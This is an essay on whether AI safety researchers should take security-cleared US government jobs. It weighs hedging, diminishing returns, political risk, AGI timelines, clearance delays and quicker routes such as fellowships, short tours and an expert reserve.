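A cleared career can't be a small hedge in the way an investment can. People sometimes call it a hedge, meaning that it would turn out well in the futures where their other efforts turn out badly. An investor can get that kind of protection by putting 5% of their money into something that pays only in a crisis. Joining the NSA takes a full background investigation and a move to Maryland, so a person can't commit just 5% of a career to it. They can switch jobs later, but at any one time they hold a single position, which may not suit the future they are in.

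The AI safety field can hedge. Twenty people in cleared jobs would be under 2% of its roughly 1,100 known staff, and they would be in place if a state project began. The rest could go on preparing for other futures. The field may therefore be right to want people inside in case of a government takeover, but whether a particular person has a reason to go depends on whether enough people are already there.

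Returns fall as more people enter because the first arrivals take the most useful tasks. The first person in an office who can tell a strong test from a weak one may change how the office works, while the tenth mostly helps the other nine. Suppose that in a state project each additional insider achieves 10% less than the one before, starting from 10 points, while outsiders still achieve 3 and L stays at 1. The first insider's break-even probability is 12.5%, but the tenth's is about 53%. The thirteenth would achieve more outside even if a state project were certain.

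The returns to adding people may rise a little before they fall. One person who keeps raising the same worry is easy to ignore, and two or three in the same office could achieve more than two or three times as much. Ten offices with nobody from the field would need more than ten people in total, so the field is probably a long way from having too many people overall, though it could have too many in one fashionable office.

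Secrecy makes it hard for people to coordinate who enters these careers. A newcomer can count the safety researchers at a nonprofit from its website, but can't look up how many like-minded people already work at the NSA. Many people may read the same career advice and apply in the same year, or they may stay away because they assume others have already gone. Programs that place people in government have at least a partial count, so applicants would benefit from asking them.

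Someone who cares only about the total good the field does has no special reason to choose a career that is safe in every future. They should go where one more person adds the most, even if the work is unlikely to prove useful. Most people also want to avoid spending their thirties preparing for something that never happens. That is a good reason, though a personal one, to prefer a job with a decent result in several futures.

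### How a hostile government spoils several payoffs at once

Spreading people across different jobs protects the field only if those jobs don't all become useless together. An NSA tester, a CAISI tester and a cleared engineer at an AI company all depend on the same administration. If each job had an independent 20% chance of becoming useless, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%. If that 20% risk came entirely from one hostile administration ending all three, the chance would be 20%.

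Events in 2026 came close to this. Within a few months, the administration forced out CAISI's new director because of links to Anthropic, told CAISI to pause its public reports, and ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The June memorandum on AI in national security could extend the same treatment to other suppliers. It directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of acting against its policies, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year (White House). One of those policies is that no company should be able to block the use of an AI system that the military depends on. A cleared researcher could therefore lose their classified work because their company's chief executive refused to sign an agreement.

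A hostile government would also reduce the payoff from a state project. A president who takes over the AI companies in a crisis may be in a hurry and may think safety specialists would slow the work down. In that case, even with p at 100%, the insider who waited for the project would have no role in it. This possibility is one of the better reasons to use a figure like one in five.

A serious counterargument is that a careful official is hardest to replace in an administration that doesn't care about safety, since nobody else in the room will object. Attitudes can also change quickly. In June, Newhouse (2026) reported in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the federal personnel office was recruiting again after a year of pushing employees out, with methods that the Biden administration had also used. But an official has to keep the job until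 attitudes change, and many people didn't last that long.

To protect itself against a hostile administration, the field needs people whose jobs don't depend on the president. They could work for universities, state governments, foreign institutes such as Britain's, or Congress, where members choose their own staff. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. 80,000 Hours suggests that the new Congress could use funding bills to build up the government's testing center and could question company staff under oath. It would have more trouble passing tough new rules, since overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The careers of campaigners and investigators are even less exposed to a hostile administration, which may give them more to campaign against and investigate.

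### Short timelines and slow entry

Suppose someone applies to an intelligence agency in January 2027, waits six months for an offer and then a year for a Top Secret clearance. They start in July 2028. Someone else applies for an uncleared federal fellowship at the same time and starts in May 2027. If the most important decisions about AI are over by the end of 2028, the cleared person gets six months of work before then and the fellow gets 20. If those decisions are over by the end of 2030, the figures are 30 months and 44. If they are over by the end of 2035, the figures are 90 and 104, so the delay hardly matters.

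Many people close to the technology expect the early dates. 80,000 Hours reports that many technical staff, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, think companies could hand AI research over entirely to AI as early as 2027, or else in 2028 or 2029. In its own article on timelines, 80,000 Hours considers the heads of the AI companies too optimistic, but still sees a serious case for AGI by 2030 and puts the chance by 2035 above 50%. In a November 2025 piece on surge hiring, LawAI wrote that the United States could plausibly face a crisis in which AI plays a decisive role within two to five years, which means the person who starts in July 2028 could miss it.

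Slow entry greatly raises the break-even probability. In the first version of the example, if the delay takes up half of the insider's useful time and none of the outsider's, the insider's scores fall from 10 and 4 to 5 and 2. G shrinks to 2, L grows to 3, and the break-even probability rises from 12.5% to 60%.

The delay also reduces the chance that the person is in place when a project begins. If a project has a 10% chance of starting by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the four years, the person who starts work in July 2028 is in place for only 6.25 of those ten percentage points. In the other 3.75, the project begins while they are still waiting for a security clearance.

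Expecting AGI within two or three years makes it less worthwhile to apply for a cleared job but more worthwhile to stay in one, because people who hold a clearance have already waited for it. An NSA tester with five years' experience could influence a sudden decision next spring, and nobody who applies today could replace them by then.

Longer timelines help newcomers by giving them more time to reach a senior post and giving a government project more time to begin.

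### Cheaper ways to keep the option

Someone who thinks a takeover is possible but unlikely can choose from several routes that offer some of the benefit of a full cleared career but require giving up less.

| Route | What the person gives up if no project comes | Main weakness if a project does come |
|---|---|---|
| Short government tour | Up to two years of other work | The tour may have ended |
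| Rapid fellowship | A period away from research or industry | The fellow may lack a clearance |
| Vetted reserve | Probably some days of training a year | Reservists wait for a call and only give advice |
| Cleared work at an AI company | Very little | It depends on the company's standing with the government |
| Joining after launch | Nothing | Hiring and vetting take months |

Routes that give up little can be the best choice over quite a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a reservist gives up 0.1 points if there is no project and gains a quarter of the full insider's advantage if there is one. If we generously assume that every insider ends up in a role that matters, the reserve is worth joining once the probability of a project passes about 5%, and a full cleared career becomes better than the reserve at about 15%. If only one insider in five gets such a role, and the reservist still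 gets a quarter of the smaller advantage, those thresholds rise to about 22% and 46%.

Short tours are the most established route. The Tech Force, a federal program that places technologists in agencies for two years, had taken on about 500 engineers by mid-November (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). The Pentagon runs its own recruitment under the program, called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). For a job that needs a Top Secret clearance, getting the clearance could take almost as long as the two-year tour.

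Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship tries to shorten the wait by placing experienced technical and policy people in federal offices on an accelerated schedule. Horizon Launchpad presents it as suitable even for people who want to try out public service. Because the fellowship follows current needs, a fellow is more likely to land in an office that matters this year than someone who chose an agency five years ago. A fellow who starts without a clearance might also get one if the office has classified work and agrees to sponsor them.

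The reserve is closer to existing than it was in the summer. On December 1 the federal personnel office published a draft recruitment page by mistake and quickly took it down. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), citing The Washington Sun, reports that volunteers would keep their ordinary jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies about where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If that means applicants must already have a clearance, the reserve would keep former insiders available but give nobody else a way in. LawAI's proposed reserve would avoid this problem because the government would sponsor its members' clearances.

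Volunteers would also stay out of matters tied to their own employers. This is a sensible rule against corruption, but in an emergency involving an OpenAI model, it would presumably prevent the government from consulting the reservists who know the model best.

Small Wars Journal (2026) called the reserve "novel and untested" and listed clearance times, private-sector pay and conflicts over intellectual property among its problems. A later president could also drop it, because it rests on a memorandum. ARI's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* proposes writing a similar reserve of cleared experts into the annual defense bill so that it would last longer.

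Someone doing cleared work at a company probably loses very little if no project comes, because they stay close to the most capable models. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic's engineers in which cleared specialists help test and harden commercial models for national security use. If the government took command of such a company, those specialists would already know the models and hold clearances. The weakness of this option is that it depends entirely on the employer's fortunes, so someone who wants it should consider the company's relationship with the administration as well as its research.

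### What LawAI found about hiring in a hurry

Whether people can wait to join a government AGI project until it launches depends on how fast the government can hire outsiders. LawAI compared the three fastest hiring routes and found obstacles in each.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to an agency for two years, with a possible extension to four, and keep paying their salary. Companies can't lend staff this way, so METR could lend a tester but Anthropic couldn't lend a researcher. The lender can end the loan at any time, and LawAI points out that a lender may refuse to give up its experts during the crisis that makes the government want them.

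An agency can hire a company's researcher as an expert or consultant, either unpaid or at up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, but not to do work that its regular employees do. A third set of rules, Schedule A, allows a broader range of work, though the government must pay the full cost at federal rates. Federal conflict-of-interest rules generally apply to all three routes. They are a particular problem for people at AI companies, who often hold a lot of their employer's stock and would be unlikely to sell it for a few weeks of government service.

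Agencies can remove much of the delay by preparing. An agency can hire and clear someone in advance, then leave them in their normal job on "zero-hour" status until it needs them. It can also grant an interim clearance, which can save several months, but some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

These findings may not fully apply to a government AGI project, because LawAI studied emergencies that call for outside help for days, weeks or perhaps months. The special status it recommends for reservists generally covers up to 130 days of service a year, whereas an AGI project would run for years and need permanent staff. The project's leaders would also have more money and political backing than an ordinary agency hiring a consultant, so they might get people through vetting much faster. The reserve could still be a way in, since its members would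 already have clearances, and LawAI suggests that the government might make it easier for them to move into federal jobs later.

At short notice, the government can give outside experts access more easily than authority. People on loan and consultants can lead projects but can't supervise federal employees. Contractors can give advice, but by law only officials can make decisions on the government's behalf, and agencies must have their own staff who can judge the quality of the advice. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists made a similar point about the leaked reserve, telling The Washington Sun that the government needs more than a "band aid" of outside advisers.

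A state project that drew on outside experts would still need some officials who understood AI safety before it began, to decide which experts to call and what to do with their warnings. A few dozen officials, spread across the main agencies, might be enough, and a larger reserve of outside experts would make each official more useful.
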